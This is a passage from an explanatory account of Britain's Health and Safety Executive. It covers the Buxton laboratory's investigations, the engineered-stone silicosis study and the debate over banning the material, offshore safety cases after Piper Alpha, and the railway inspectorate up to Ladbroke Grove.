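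In 1995 HSE loosened that tie by turning the division into an agency, the Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL), with its own board and its own accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for a body's spending. HSE says the change encouraged a more commercial relationship between customer and contractor, with HSE as one of the customers. HSL had more freedom to manage itself and look for other clients. But its priorities now depended more on who was paying, and customers are unlikely to pay for research into a danger they haven't noticed yet.

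In 2005 HSL opened a new building at Harpur Hill, moved its Sheffield staff into it and sold the Sheffield site to the university there. The agency kept its separate board until 2015, when HSE took back direct management. HSE renamed it the Science and Research Centre in 2018. The scientists lost some independence but no longer had to treat HSE as a customer. In the UK government's 2023 review of HSE, Gill Weeks described continuing difficulties with electronic communication between Buxton and the rest of HSE. HSL had run its own networks, and more than 120 specialist software tools were still being moved to HSE's systems. HSE planned to finish the move in March 2025.

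### What the scientists do

When an inspector brings back a broken chain or a sample of dust, HSE's engineers and chemists can find out why the chain broke or what the dust contains. Their results may become evidence for a prosecution or show that there are no grounds for one. Rail Engineer's *Health and Safety Laboratory* lists the train crashes at Ladbroke Grove, Potters Bar and Grayrigg, and some accidents at amusement parks, among those that HSL helped to investigate. More recent cases in HSE's *Annual science review* (2026) include leaks of thousands of litres of highly corrosive acid.

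The site is large enough for experiments that would be impossible in an ordinary laboratory. Test vehicles run down the sides of a valley on one 265-metre track and crash on the valley floor. Staff can drop objects from a tower at heights of up to 25 metres. Much of the current work concerns batteries and hydrogen. The list of publications that HSE (2026) updated in July includes studies of the gases that failing lithium-ion cells give off and of how hydrogen affects the steel in pipelines. The pipeline research supports a standard by feeding into HSE's own model for estimating pipeline risk.

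Other scientists measure what workers breathe or absorb. At two slate quarries, HSE researchers found that some of the jobs around slate splitting released silica dust and had no controls. HSE's guidance did not cover those jobs until a new version in October 2019. The chemists also compare their methods with those of laboratories abroad. A 2026 article co-written by HSE scientists reports an international trial of three ways to measure quartz with X-rays. These comparisons matter in court, because a defence lawyer will exploit any difference between two laboratories' measurements of the same sample.

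### The King's Cross fire

At about half past seven in the evening on 18 November 1987, a fire started under a wooden escalator at King's Cross underground station in London. Fifteen minutes later it flashed over, spreading flames through the whole ticket hall almost at once. The fire killed 31 people and injured 100. Investigators had to explain how it had grown so quickly.

Fire experts doubted the results of the computer modelling. Hot gas rises, so they expected the flames to stand up from the steps towards the roof of the shaft. In the model, the flames lay down and travelled along the slope of the escalator. Running the model again could not show whether this was a real effect or a mistake in the model.

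HSE's scientists therefore built a one-third scale model at Buxton and recreated the fire. Because a small fire does not automatically behave like a large one, fire engineers often scale heat output with length to the power of 2.5, so a fire in a one-third model should release about a sixteenth of the heat of the original. The flames in the model lay down along the slope, as the computer simulation had predicted, and the fire flashed over, as witnesses had described.

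Scientists later named this the trench effect. A fire pulls in air from all around it. On an escalator, the solid sides block air from the left and right, so most of it comes from below, and this current presses the flames onto the steps higher up. The flames heat the wood there until it gives off flammable gas and catches fire. The larger fire then pulls in air faster, which presses the flames down harder, until burning gas bursts out of the top of the shaft. According to HSE, nobody knew of the effect before King's Cross.

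The computer model, the burning replica and the witness accounts had different weaknesses, but all supported the same explanation. One experiment at reduced scale cannot show that every detail was the same on the night. London Underground later replaced its wooden escalators.

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded with much more force than engineers expected from a cloud in the open air. Rail Engineer includes Buncefield among HSL's investigations. Here too, the experts' assumptions had been wrong before the accident, and a regulator without its own scientists would have had to rely on explanations from people who had shared those assumptions.

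### Engineered stone: from measurements to a ban on work

Engineered stone, which kitchen showrooms usually call quartz, is crushed stone bound with resin and contains up to 95% crystalline silica. Cutting it releases dust fine enough to reach deep into the lungs, where it causes silicosis, an incurable scarring. Silicosis usually takes decades to develop in people who work with natural stone, but HSE says recent cases suggest engineered stone can cause it in months or years.

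Doctors reported the first eight British cases in 2024. The median age was 34, one worker had died and two had needed assessment for a lung transplant, according to *Engineered Stone And The New Epidemic Of Lung Fibrosis* (Irwin Mitchell, 2026), an article by a lawyer who specialises in silicosis cases. *Control of risk from stone dust containing high levels of crystalline silica* (Keen, 2025) reported that the total had reached 42 by late 2025, including a few cases of a related lymph node disease. Forty of the patients were stonemasons, and 26 were under 45.

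Chris Keen is HSE's principal occupational hygienist. The same presentation gives the first results of a study by HSE's scientists. They visited six worktop workshops they had picked as examples of good practice. Workers wore air samplers, and the scientists calculated each person's average exposure over an eight-hour day. The legal limit for this kind of dust in Britain is 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre.

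| Job | Measurements | Median (mg/m³) | Highest (mg/m³) | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw operators | 16 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Saw and water-jet operators | 12 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Operators of computer-controlled machines | 17 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Edge polishers | 18 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Hand finishers | 52 | 0.033 | 0.154 | 3 |
| Workers on several tasks | 10 | 0.019 | 0.118 | 1 |
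| Other staff | 30 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Stonemasons | 6 | 0.250 | 0.821 | 4 |

Most of these people worked with water running over the blade or polishing pad, and nearly all were under the limit. The stonemasons often cut dry, using extraction to catch the dust. Their median exposure was between seven and eight times that of the hand finishers, whose work was the most similar. That is a wide gap, though there were only six measurements. HSE concluded that dry methods typically give five to ten times the exposure of wet methods with equivalent tools.

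The study also found that water alone was not enough. It turns the dust into a mist that still contains silica, and the scientists saw mist escaping through the open tops of machines. Workshops that recycled their water were sometimes spraying silica back at the stone. Some otherwise careful firms still did a little dry cutting, which could be enough to push a worker over the daily exposure limit. Only one of the six sites gave its workers chest X-rays.

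In May 2026 HSE published a guidance sheet based on this work, *Cutting and polishing engineered stone using powered hand-held rotary tools*. It tells employers to choose stone with the lowest silica content, use tools with a water supply, control the mist, provide powered respirators and monitor workers' health. HSE also announced more than 1,000 inspections over the following year, about one-fifteenth of the total it had completed the year before.

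HSE's press release described the measures in the sheet as legal requirements, but according to the sheet, following it is not compulsory. The statements are compatible, though a small firm could easily misread them. Under the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, employers must prevent exposure or, where that is not reasonably practicable, control it adequately. A firm may use a different method if it can show that this protects workers at least as well. In practice that rules out most dry cutting, although Parliament has not changed the law. The guidance has the same role as the technical note on asbestos that the factory inspectors published after 1969.

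By the end of May inspectors had served prohibition notices on four companies, according to HSE's *Businesses ordered to stop work with engineered stone after failing safety inspections* (2026). All four lacked adequate controls, and inspectors also found faults such as poor respirators and unguarded machines. HSE reported in a late July bulletin, *Engineered stone* (2026), that some firms were still cutting dry. Measurements from real workshops make prohibition notices much easier to defend if a firm appeals.

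### Whether to ban the material

Doctors, trade unions and campaigners want the government to ban engineered stone, as Australia did in 2024. Jo Feary, the lung specialist who led the study of the first eight cases, has called for urgent action because silicosis affects people in their twenties and thirties and has no treatment. Other doctors have warned that migrants and workers in small firms may face the greatest danger, according to IBTimes UK's *'Killer Kitchens'*. Coroners have also called for steps like Australia's, according to the law firm CMS's *Cutting it out*.

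The trade magazine kbbreview reports in *Will new guidelines solve the UK's silicosis crisis?* that Australian regulators concluded the risks could not be controlled in real workplaces, especially in small workshops that cut dry, though they did not argue that safe cutting was impossible. Australia already had rules on safe cutting, and workers still fell ill. A ban removes the need to check thousands of separate cuts, and it also covers fitters who trim worktops in customers' kitchens. One installer told kbbreview that he had often seen people do this without any dust control.

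HSE says the controls work, and it concluded that making firms use them was the most effective and proportionate response. Mike Calcutt, one of its deputy directors, told kbbreview that HSE would not have chosen this course if the controls could not protect workers. He said inspectors aimed to visit everyone who uses engineered stone, which he thought meant more than a thousand workplaces. The British Occupational Hygiene Society, the professional body for specialists in workplace exposure, welcomed the guidance and blamed the worst cases on firms that flout the law.

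HSE's study supports only part of this answer. The scientists visited six good workshops, so the results show what a careful firm can achieve, while the campaigners are worried about careless ones. Even in these workshops, at least a tenth of the hand finishers' measurements would have exceeded Australia's exposure limit, which is half of Britain's. HSE has also published little detail for outsiders to check. As of July, its list of 2026 publications included the work on controlling stone dust only as a conference talk.

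Another of HSE's findings supports a ban on high-silica stone. HSE concluded from its research that stone with less silica is available at the same quality, which leaves firms no good reason to keep using the more dangerous kind. If so, a ban would cost the industry and its customers little. HSE could reply that the law already requires firms to switch where this is reasonably practicable, but the guidance deliberately does not define high or low silica content, so an inspector who wants to order a firm to change its supplier has no figure to point to. Australia's ban applies to engineered stone with more than 1% crystalline silica, which is easy to check.

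Ministers have not ruled out a ban. In a written answer of September 2026, the minister Sir Stephen Timms said that HSE would use its inspection results to judge whether further restrictions on supply and use were needed (UK Parliament, *Silica*, 2026). This is a reasonable test, since inspections will show how ordinary firms behave. Its value will depend on whether HSE publishes the share of workshops that failed, as well as the number of notices. Waiting also puts at risk people who are still breathing the dust. By June 2026 Sky News had counted more than 50 confirmed British cases of silicosis and four deaths (Cyprus Mail, *‘Killer kitchens’ a cause of silicosis*, 2026).

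### An under-used site with a fixed bill

Weeks admired the work at Buxton but thought its laboratories and offices were "not being sufficiently utilised". She wanted HSE to consider turning the site into a national centre for research on the safety of hydrogen, batteries and other low-carbon technology. HSE will have to regulate these technologies, and if its scientists do not work with the firms developing them, it may fall behind and companies may build plants that it later judges unsafe. Earlier plans to make more use of the site had achieved little when ministers' priorities changed.

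The building is expensive whether or not it is full. HSE obtained it under a private finance contract, in which a company pays for construction and the public body pays an annual charge for decades. The contract covers Buxton and HSE's headquarters at Bootle and ends in 2035. In 2021/22 the two buildings cost £11.7 million, about half of HSE's spending on premises.

Treasury rules make it harder to spread that cost, because HSE must recover the full economic cost of any work that outsiders pay for, including a share of the building's cost. Weeks found that this restricted HSE's access to some funding, such as grants from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research.

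A hypothetical hydrogen project needs £300,000 for staff and materials, and its share of the building's cost is £100,000. If a funder offers £320,000, HSE must turn the grant down because it does not cover the full £400,000. Yet the grant would pay for all the extra work and leave £20,000 towards a building that HSE has to pay for anyway. Weeks suggested that HSE might leave the full cost of the private finance contract out of such bids.

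She also called the existing rule prudent, and it does have a purpose. If HSE charged an oil company only for staff and materials, taxpayers would pay for part of the company's research, and private laboratories would face a subsidised competitor. The case for an exception is much better for public research grants than for commercial work, because taxpayers fund both the grant and the laboratory.

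Smaller rules also waste time. More than 100 of HSE's scientific instruments need regular servicing and calibration, which costs around £1,000 each. At the time of the review, HSE had to submit a separate request for every instrument every year, and officials had refused to let it combine several requests on one form.

Besides money, the scientists' attitudes were an obstacle. Weeks found that they were comfortable working for HSE, less comfortable working for other departments and least comfortable working for industry. She regarded this as a limitation, though it is understandable, because their HSE colleagues might later prosecute a customer.

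### Selling advice to firms that HSE inspects

HSE sells research, testing, consultancy and training to private companies, and advertises its scientists' knowledge of regulation as an advantage to them. A scientist who has helped a company design a plant may be slow to tell an inspector that the design is bad. A company that has paid for advice may expect leniency, and a competitor may suspect that it got some. In H21, a hydrogen project at Buxton, HSE's partners designed and built the test facility while HSE's scientists advised on the design and helped run it. The project gave HSE knowledge that it could hardly have got from reports, but also a stake in technology that it has to regulate.

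Training creates a different temptation, because a body that earns money from a course has a small financial reason to promote the rules or methods it teaches. HSE's July bulletin on engineered stone reported the prohibition notices and ended with an advertisement for a one-day course on silica, which firms can take at Buxton. HSL also reviewed a method that the rail regulator uses to judge how well companies manage risk, concluded that it worked well, and later signed an agreement to deliver training in it. Neither example shows that the science was wrong.

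Several safeguards limit the danger. Inspectors, not the scientists who sell advice, decide whether to serve a notice. A tribunal can hear the firm's own experts and reach a different view of the facts, as one did with Chevron's stairways. Full cost recovery makes it harder to favour a client with a low price. HSE's scientists also publish in academic journals, where others can criticise their methods, and HSE listed 21 such articles for the first part of 2026. An ethics panel reviewed the stone-dust study, but such panels mainly protect research participants.

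None of these safeguards deals directly with a scientist who has worked for a company and must then give evidence about it. HSE's page for prospective clients has no rule on this and does not list the companies that have paid for its work. A public list of clients would let a rival firm or a trade union see when HSE was investigating one of its own customers, and HSE already publishes a comparable register of the notices it serves.

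## Offshore oil and gas, moved into HSE after Piper Alpha

Until 1991 the Department of Energy had a conflict of interest offshore, because it both promoted oil and gas production and inspected the platforms for safety. HSE took over the inspections after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988.

### Why the Department of Energy kept offshore safety

In the 1970s the Department of Energy dealt with platform strength, fires and blowouts, the Department of Trade with ships and their crews, and HSE with offshore workers' general health and safety. In 1978 the government appointed a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a consultant and professor of industrial safety, to review the rules. The committee reported in 1980 that the regulations overlapped and sometimes conflicted, and recommended that one agency take the lead.

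Six of its eight members wanted the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division to regulate offshore safety. The other two, both trade union officials, wanted HSE, because they thought a ministry that promoted an industry could not be relied on to police it.

The government followed the majority. The energy minister Hamish Gray told the Commons that platforms crowd high-pressure equipment and living quarters into a small space, and that no other part of government had inspectors who understood them (Hansard, 1980). Those inspectors also needed constant access to the department's geologists and reservoir engineers, who were in short supply and advised ministers on developing the oilfields. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell pointed out that the same experts could advise whichever body ran safety. Gray replied that dividing the two subjects would be a mistake, and that splitting up a small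 group of experts was a greater danger than any conflict of interest.

HSE still shared formal responsibility for offshore safety, though it had almost no staff of its own working on it. The Department of Energy enforced the 1974 Act offshore as HSE's agent and answered to the Health and Safety Commission, and HSE lent it four inspectors.

### The permit system and the inspections

Offshore crews use permits to work so that one job does not endanger another. A fitter needs a permit before dismantling a valve, and control room staff should know about the permit before anyone starts the connected equipment.

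On Piper Alpha, one of two pumps for condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, was out of service for maintenance. Fitters had removed its pressure relief valve under a separate permit and covered the opening with a metal plate, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. At about 9.45 p.m. the other pump stopped and the night shift could not restart it. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the men then tried to start the first pump without knowing that its valve was missing, and that condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. He considered this the most likely explanation, but it was not proven, because much of the wreckage stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died.

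Cullen found that the permit system had been failing for some time. A worker had died in September 1987 after similar failures in permits and in the handover between shifts. The Department of Energy investigated and a court fined the operator, Occidental, but the same weaknesses remained the following summer.

Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry for *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed faults that were easy to find. Cullen blamed a persistent shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but also doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. An inspector who samples equipment may find a broken ladder,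 but has no reason to check how the night shift learns which equipment the day shift has dismantled.

Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, told the Commons in November 1990 that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the Piper Alpha disaster, or one for every 27. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 (Hansard, 1990). The two figures are not directly comparable because Dobson's covers only field inspectors and is for 1988.

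### Cullen's reasons for choosing HSE

Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. He wanted one regulator for offshore safety and concluded "on balance" that it should be inside HSE. He proposed a separate division with a clear identity, its own specialist inspectors and a chief executive who reported directly to the head of HSE. The operators had also asked for a single regulator to replace the existing four, and for audits of how companies managed safety (*UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity*, Oil & Gas Journal).

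Accounts differ on why Cullen chose HSE. Scott and Bunn (2018) write in *Piper Alpha* that the Department of Energy was unsuited to running the new system because of its other responsibilities. Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had not based his choice on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but he published the report the same day, so MPs could check his claims. On his account, the conflict of interest that had worried the two union officials in 1980 did not cause the disaster.

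Separation was still a sensible precaution, since a ministry may be lenient with an industry without leaving evidence of it. The government's main objection to separation also proved weak. In April 1991 the department's safety specialists moved to HSE along with their work, roughly as Dalyell had suggested eleven years earlier.

The government also raised the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to a planned £35 million in 1994/95, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), a conference paper by Tony Barrell, the first head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division. The division grew from about 100 staff to 226, including 108 inspectors, in its first year. Any improvement after 1991 may therefore owe as much to the extra inspectors as to the change of regulator.

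The energy ministry still had influence over the rules after the inspectors moved to HSE. Charles Woolfson, an academic critic of the offshore regime, later wrote in *Times Higher Education* about confidential papers from the 1990s. They showed the operators' association and the Department of Trade and Industry, which had taken over energy policy, drawing up a list of regulations to cut. However, the department no longer managed the inspectors who enforced those regulations.

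### From submission to inspection

Like the Robens committee, Cullen thought many of the old rules prescribed solutions and had fallen behind the technology. He proposed goal-setting regulations, with detailed rules kept for a few subjects, and a safety case for every installation. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

The operator writes the safety case, and must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its safety management system is adequate, including for permits, handovers and the supervision of contractors. The case has to include arrangements for independent audits of that system, a temporary refuge for the crew, and an evacuation plan. The operator consults the workers' safety committee on the main points.

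HSE specialists check whether the evidence in a safety case supports the operator's claims. The regulations require operators to submit safety cases well in advance, so that HSE can question them before a company commits to a design. Operators use numerical risk estimates, but Barrell warned that these should support engineering judgement and not replace it.

An offshore installation cannot lawfully operate unless HSE accepts its safety case. Onshore chemical plants already sent HSE safety reports under regulations of 1984, but those reports only had to supply certain information. An offshore operator has to demonstrate that its arrangements are adequate, and Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent for HSE to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded. Acceptance means that HSE is satisfied with the operator's argument. It does not guarantee that the platform is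 safe, and the operator keeps the legal responsibility.

A company must submit a revised safety case and wait for acceptance before making a material change, such as adding a compressor, or dismantling a fixed platform. The owner of a mobile drilling rig needs a safety case before bringing the rig into British waters to work. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* sets out these rules.

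HSE reviews some of the company's own audits and carries out others itself. Inspectors also go offshore to compare the platform with its safety case. In a later debate, Wakeham summarised the regulator's job as probing the company's assessments, auditing its monitoring and testing the results (Hansard (1991)).

### A gas fire next to the refuge

A hypothetical platform has 80 people on board and a gas compressor close to their refuge. The operator's engineers estimate that a large fire will start at the compressor once in 1,000 years. The refuge wall can withstand such a fire for an hour if water sprays keep it cool, and the crew need 40 minutes to gather and leave by lifeboat. The engineers assume the sprays will fail in one fire out of ten, and when that happens they expect the wall to give way early and half the crew to die.

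The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.004 a year, or 0.1 over a working life of 25 years. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, a wall that would survive without sprays is worth £200,000. It costs £500,000, two and a half times the gain. That is hardly gross disproportion, so the operator should expect to have to build it.

If the engineers had assumed that the sprays fail only once in a hundred fires, the gain would have been £20,000. The wall would then cost 25 times the gain, and the operator could reasonably refuse to build it. The decision depends on the failure rate, which nobody can check by reading the safety case. An inspector has to ask for the spray test records, find out how often the tests failed, and watch the crew run a test.

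On Piper Alpha, the diesel fire pumps had been set to manual start during diving work, despite a recommendation to change the practice, and nobody got them started. Even if they had run, scale would have blocked a substantial number of the spray heads. Occidental had known about the scale for a long time but had not finished replacing the pipes.

### Whether the platforms became safer

No accident on a platform in British waters since Piper Alpha has killed anywhere near as many people. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the risk has fallen, because disasters on this scale were always rare. By the end of 1988 the British sector had been producing for about twenty years and had suffered one. At that rate, the chance of avoiding another in the 33 years since 1993 would be about one in five.

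Less serious events are more frequent and would make a better test, but they are hard to compare before and after the move to HSE. Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database of leaks and ignitions, which suggests that nobody had kept a full count before. Death rates are hard to compare for a different reason: 167 people died in one night on Piper Alpha, so almost any later period looks good.

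Low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and in 2002 two workers died as a direct result of deteriorated equipment (from Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*). HSE responded with Key Programme 3, a three-year series of inspections that began in 2004. Inspectors covered nearly 100 platforms, rigs and other installations, about 40% of the total, and concentrated on safety-critical elements, the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse.

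Each inspection team usually had two specialists from different disciplines and a regulatory inspector, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. They questioned managers onshore, visited the installation, and graded each topic green, amber or red. In 2007 HSE reported that the plant was in "poor" physical condition at more than half of the sites. One backlog of non-routine maintenance had reached 26,000 hours, and HSE criticised senior managers for giving maintenance too little priority (SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009)). Steve Walker of HSE's offshore division said that some installations were good, but that he was worried by the variation, even within one company (Offshore Technology).

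By 2009 the industry had made good progress on the condition of its plant, though HSE wanted more. The progress did not last, and Offshore Engineer (2016) cites industry figures showing that the backlog of safety-critical maintenance rose from just over 700 hours per installation in 2010 to more than 4,000 in late 2014. Oil sold at around $100 a barrel for most of that time, so low prices cannot be the only reason companies fall behind. In November 2014 HSE served a notice on BP over the Bruce platform as part of its effort to reduce the backlog.

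In 2018 HSE wrote to operators about oil and gas leaks, warning that some had come very close to disaster. It inspected 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 because it had noted that the offshore safety record was stagnating (HSE). Samantha Peace, director of its Energy Division, said afterwards that companies were working with each other more than ever before. That may help, but it doesn't measure how well their equipment works.

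### Do safety cases become paperwork?

Critics of safety cases argue that a company can learn to write a good one without running a safe platform. Consultants can draft the case, specialists in an office can accept it, and the crew may never read it. Acceptance could even do harm if managers took it as proof that their safety work was finished, as the Robens committee had feared would happen with licences.

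Key Programme 3 gives this argument considerable support. The installations with poor plant were operating under the safety case regulations, which had not stopped managers from putting off repairs. *Offshore Oil and Gas in the UK* (Maitland et al., 2011), an independent review after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, judged the British system robust on the whole at identifying risks and measures to control them, but questioned whether companies reliably carried out those measures. The review panel included a senior official from each of the three regulators under review, so it was unlikely to be especially hostile to them.

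The review also gives the example of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades that seals a well in an emergency. HSE found that crews did not always test some functions, such as the one that closes the well when the rig loses power and contact with the controls. Testing them was technically difficult, and industry guidance did not cover it. An operator's safety case could therefore rely on a device that might not work when needed.

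Barrell replied to the critics that the document is not mainly for the regulator, because operators learn about their own hazards by working through them, and only the operator can control those hazards day to day. His argument is plausible for a company whose own engineers do the analysis, but much less so for one that buys the document from a consultant.

The safety case regime is better than the system it replaced. The inspectors who visited Piper Alpha looked at equipment, but had no systematic account of what could destroy the platform or which parts had to work to prevent it. Operators now have to provide that account, and the inspectors on Key Programme 3 could judge maintenance against it. The American commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended a similar approach for the United States, where the rules had been largely prescriptive.

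Overall, the evidence favours keeping safety cases but not relying on them without frequent visits by specialists. A regulator short of staff will be tempted to put assessing safety cases ahead of visits, because companies complain about a late acceptance but not about a missed inspection.

Workers can also tell an inspector when practice differs from the document, though they may be afraid to. Chris Mullin, a Labour MP, told the Commons in 1991 that contract workers feared a note saying "not required back" on their files if they raised questions about safety. Wakeham asked for evidence and said the government would not tolerate victimisation. In 1992 Parliament made it unfair to dismiss offshore workers for acting as safety representatives or safety committee members, but a contractor's employee without such a role could still worry about not getting the next job.

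### The offshore division loses its separate identity

In 2013 HSE merged its offshore division into a new Energy Division that also covered onshore energy. The Robens committee's reasoning offers some support for this, since corrosion and high-pressure gas pose much the same problems on land. But Cullen had asked for a separate division with a clear identity. Bob Crow, general secretary of the RMT union, said HSE's own offshore inspectors shared the workforce's concerns about the change (Energy Voice). A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News said companies had benefited from dealing with staff who had specialist offshore experience, and that the new division would find it hard to keep that expertise.

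It is hard to tell whether the merger did any damage. The maintenance backlog began to grow about three years earlier, so the merger cannot have started it. The stagnating record that HSE later noted could also have other causes, such as the age of the platforms.

The European Union adopted a directive on offshore safety in 2013 in response to Deepwater Horizon. It required each member state to have a competent authority to oversee the industry. Britain created one in 2015 as a partnership between HSE and the energy department's offshore environmental regulator, now called the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning (OPRED). Maitland and colleagues had already recommended closer cooperation, noting that HSE and the Environment Agency worked as a single authority onshore. A burst pipe on a platform can kill the crew and pollute the sea, so it makes sense for the two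 regulators to examine the operator's plans together.

The partnership continued after Britain left the EU. In April 2021 it changed its name from the Offshore Safety Directive Regulator to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), with no change to the law (Energy Institute's *Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR)*). OMAR accepts safety cases, assesses or approves plans for oil pollution emergencies, and inspects the notices that operators send in about their wells. HSE and OPRED carry out this work under a memorandum of understanding, and a Senior Oversight Board directs the partnership, which is not a separate organisation with its own staff (HSE).

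The energy department is therefore involved again in decisions about offshore installations, but it enforces only environmental law. HSE enforces safety law, so the conflict of interest that the two union officials warned about in 1980 is unlikely to return in safety regulation. It is harder to rule out in pollution regulation, because OPRED is part of the ministry responsible for the country's energy supply.

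## Railways, moved into HSE in 1990 and out in 2006

HSE took over the Railway Inspectorate in December 1990, four months before the offshore inspectors arrived. The inspectorate moved to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), which already controlled the track owner's charges to train companies, in April 2006. The inspectors kept their powers under the 1974 Act.

### Inspectors inside the transport department

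The railway inspectorate dates from 1840, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health, and began under the Board of Trade. Its officers, mostly army engineers for over a century, examined new lines before they opened and investigated crashes. Parliament tended to strengthen the law after a disaster. In 1889 runaway carriages killed 80 people near Armagh, and within months ministers had the power to make railways fit continuous brakes and interlocked signals.

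The inspectorate later passed to the transport department, which by the 1980s had a conflict of interest much like the one the Department of Energy had offshore. The transport secretary set financial limits for British Rail and London Underground's parent body, and also employed the inspectors who checked their safety. In April 1990 there were 26 railway inspectors, according to Hansard (1996).

The King's Cross fire of November 1987 and the Clapham Junction crash of 12 December 1988 had by then shown how much an inspection of equipment could miss. Near Clapham Junction, a commuter train ran into the back of another, and 35 people died. A technician who had taken one day off in 13 weeks had left an old wire hanging loose while rewiring a signal, and nobody had checked his work. The signal worked normally for two weeks, until further work nearby pushed the wire against a contact and stopped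 the signal from turning red.

Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the Clapham Junction inquiry, was mostly concerned with how British Rail organised signalling work. The Department of Transport's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989) recommended that a single project manager be responsible for the whole of a signalling scheme. According to Operations Engineer's *Belt, braces and proactive safety*, the King's Cross and Clapham inquiries moved the railways from reactive to proactive safety management.

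In February 1990 the transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, agreed to talks on moving the inspectors to HSE. There was little public pressure for the move. Hansard (1990) records that a month later his junior minister, Michael Portillo, knew of only two representations that year, one for it and one against. Parkinson announced the decision in July. His written answer gave no reasons, though the disasters and the conflict of interest are the obvious ones.

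HSE ran the inspectorate under an agency agreement that took effect on 1 December. Parkinson told the Commons in November that ministers' responsibilities would stay the same (Hansard). The transport secretary was still responsible for passengers' safety, and the employment secretary for railway workers' safety.

### Privatisation and the chain of safety cases

Until 1994 British Rail owned the main-line track, ran the trains and employed the people who maintained both. The government then split it into about a hundred businesses for sale. Railtrack took over the track, signals and stations, and about 25 operators ran passenger trains. Other firms leased out the trains or maintained the line. A fault that two British Rail departments would once have handled between them could now involve separate companies working under contract.

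HSE roughly doubled its railway staff in response to its wider responsibilities. The number of inspectors rose from 25 in 1991 to 53 in 1995, then fell to 49 by March 1996.

The government also brought in safety cases, as it had for oil platforms, but here HSE accepted or rejected Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted or rejected the train operators'. Railtrack's staff knew the network and could spot a train operator's plan that did not fit the signals on a particular route. But the train operators were also Railtrack's customers. Some of the danger to their passengers came from Railtrack's own equipment, so an assessor who took a train company's risks seriously might have had to criticise his own employer.

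### The signal at Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service left Paddington station in London, passed signal SN109 at red, and hit an incoming express at a combined speed of about 130 miles an hour. The collision killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to ORR (2024).

Trains had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. It stood on a gantry with signals for several other tracks, partly hidden by the overhead wires, and its lights were arranged unusually. Railtrack was supposed to have a committee of specialists check whether drivers could see such signals properly, but had repeatedly failed to. The driver had qualified 13 days earlier, and his training had not warned him about SN109. Low sun was shining on the signals that morning. Lord Cullen, who led this inquiry and the earlier one on Piper Alpha, thought the driver probably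 believed the signal allowed him to proceed.

The Railway Inspectorate was responsible for approving new signalling and supervising Railtrack. Cullen concluded that it could and should have done more about the signals outside Paddington. He put its failures down to a shortage of staff, a lack of vigour in pursuing problems and too much trust in the companies. Only the first is about money. The inspectors had been part of HSE for several years and had the same powers as their colleagues in factories. After the third or fourth train had passed signal SN109 at red, an inspector could have served an improvement notice giving Railtrack a few weeks to assemble its committee, at little cost.

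The crash also exposed a weakness in how the railway applied the "reasonably practicable" test. Hidden had recommended fitting the whole network with automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal. In 1995 ministers accepted that the system would cost far more than the expected saving in lives could justify. Cullen found that it would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove collision. The calculation may have been right for the network as a whole, because it averaged the benefit over thousands of signals that trains hardly ever passed at red. But it did not show what was worth spending at a signal with SN109's record, where moving the lights or changing the route might have cost a tiny fraction of a national scheme. Regulations made two months before the crash already required a cheaper system, which stops many trains but not the fastest ones, by the end of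 2003.

Cullen's second report, in September 2001, made 74 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted all of them, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Despite his criticisms, Cullen wanted HSE to remain the safety regulator. By then, new regulations had transferred the job of accepting operators' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE. Courts later fined Thames Trains £2 million and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, £4 million.

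### Taking accident investigation away from the regulator

HSE investigated the Ladbroke Grove crash even though its own inspectors had been responsible for overseeing Railtrack. Cullen recommended a separate investigator, partly because a regulator cannot credibly judge its own part in an accident. A separate investigator is also useful when the regulator has done nothing wrong. HSE investigates partly to decide whether to prosecute, so people who know what happened have reason to be careful about what they tell it.

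The Rail Accident Investigation Branch started work in October 2005. By then European law required both a safety authority and an accident investigation body, according to an ORR document on the directive. The branch looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame or bring prosecutions. Its rules protect witness statements much more strongly than section 20 of the 1974 Act does.

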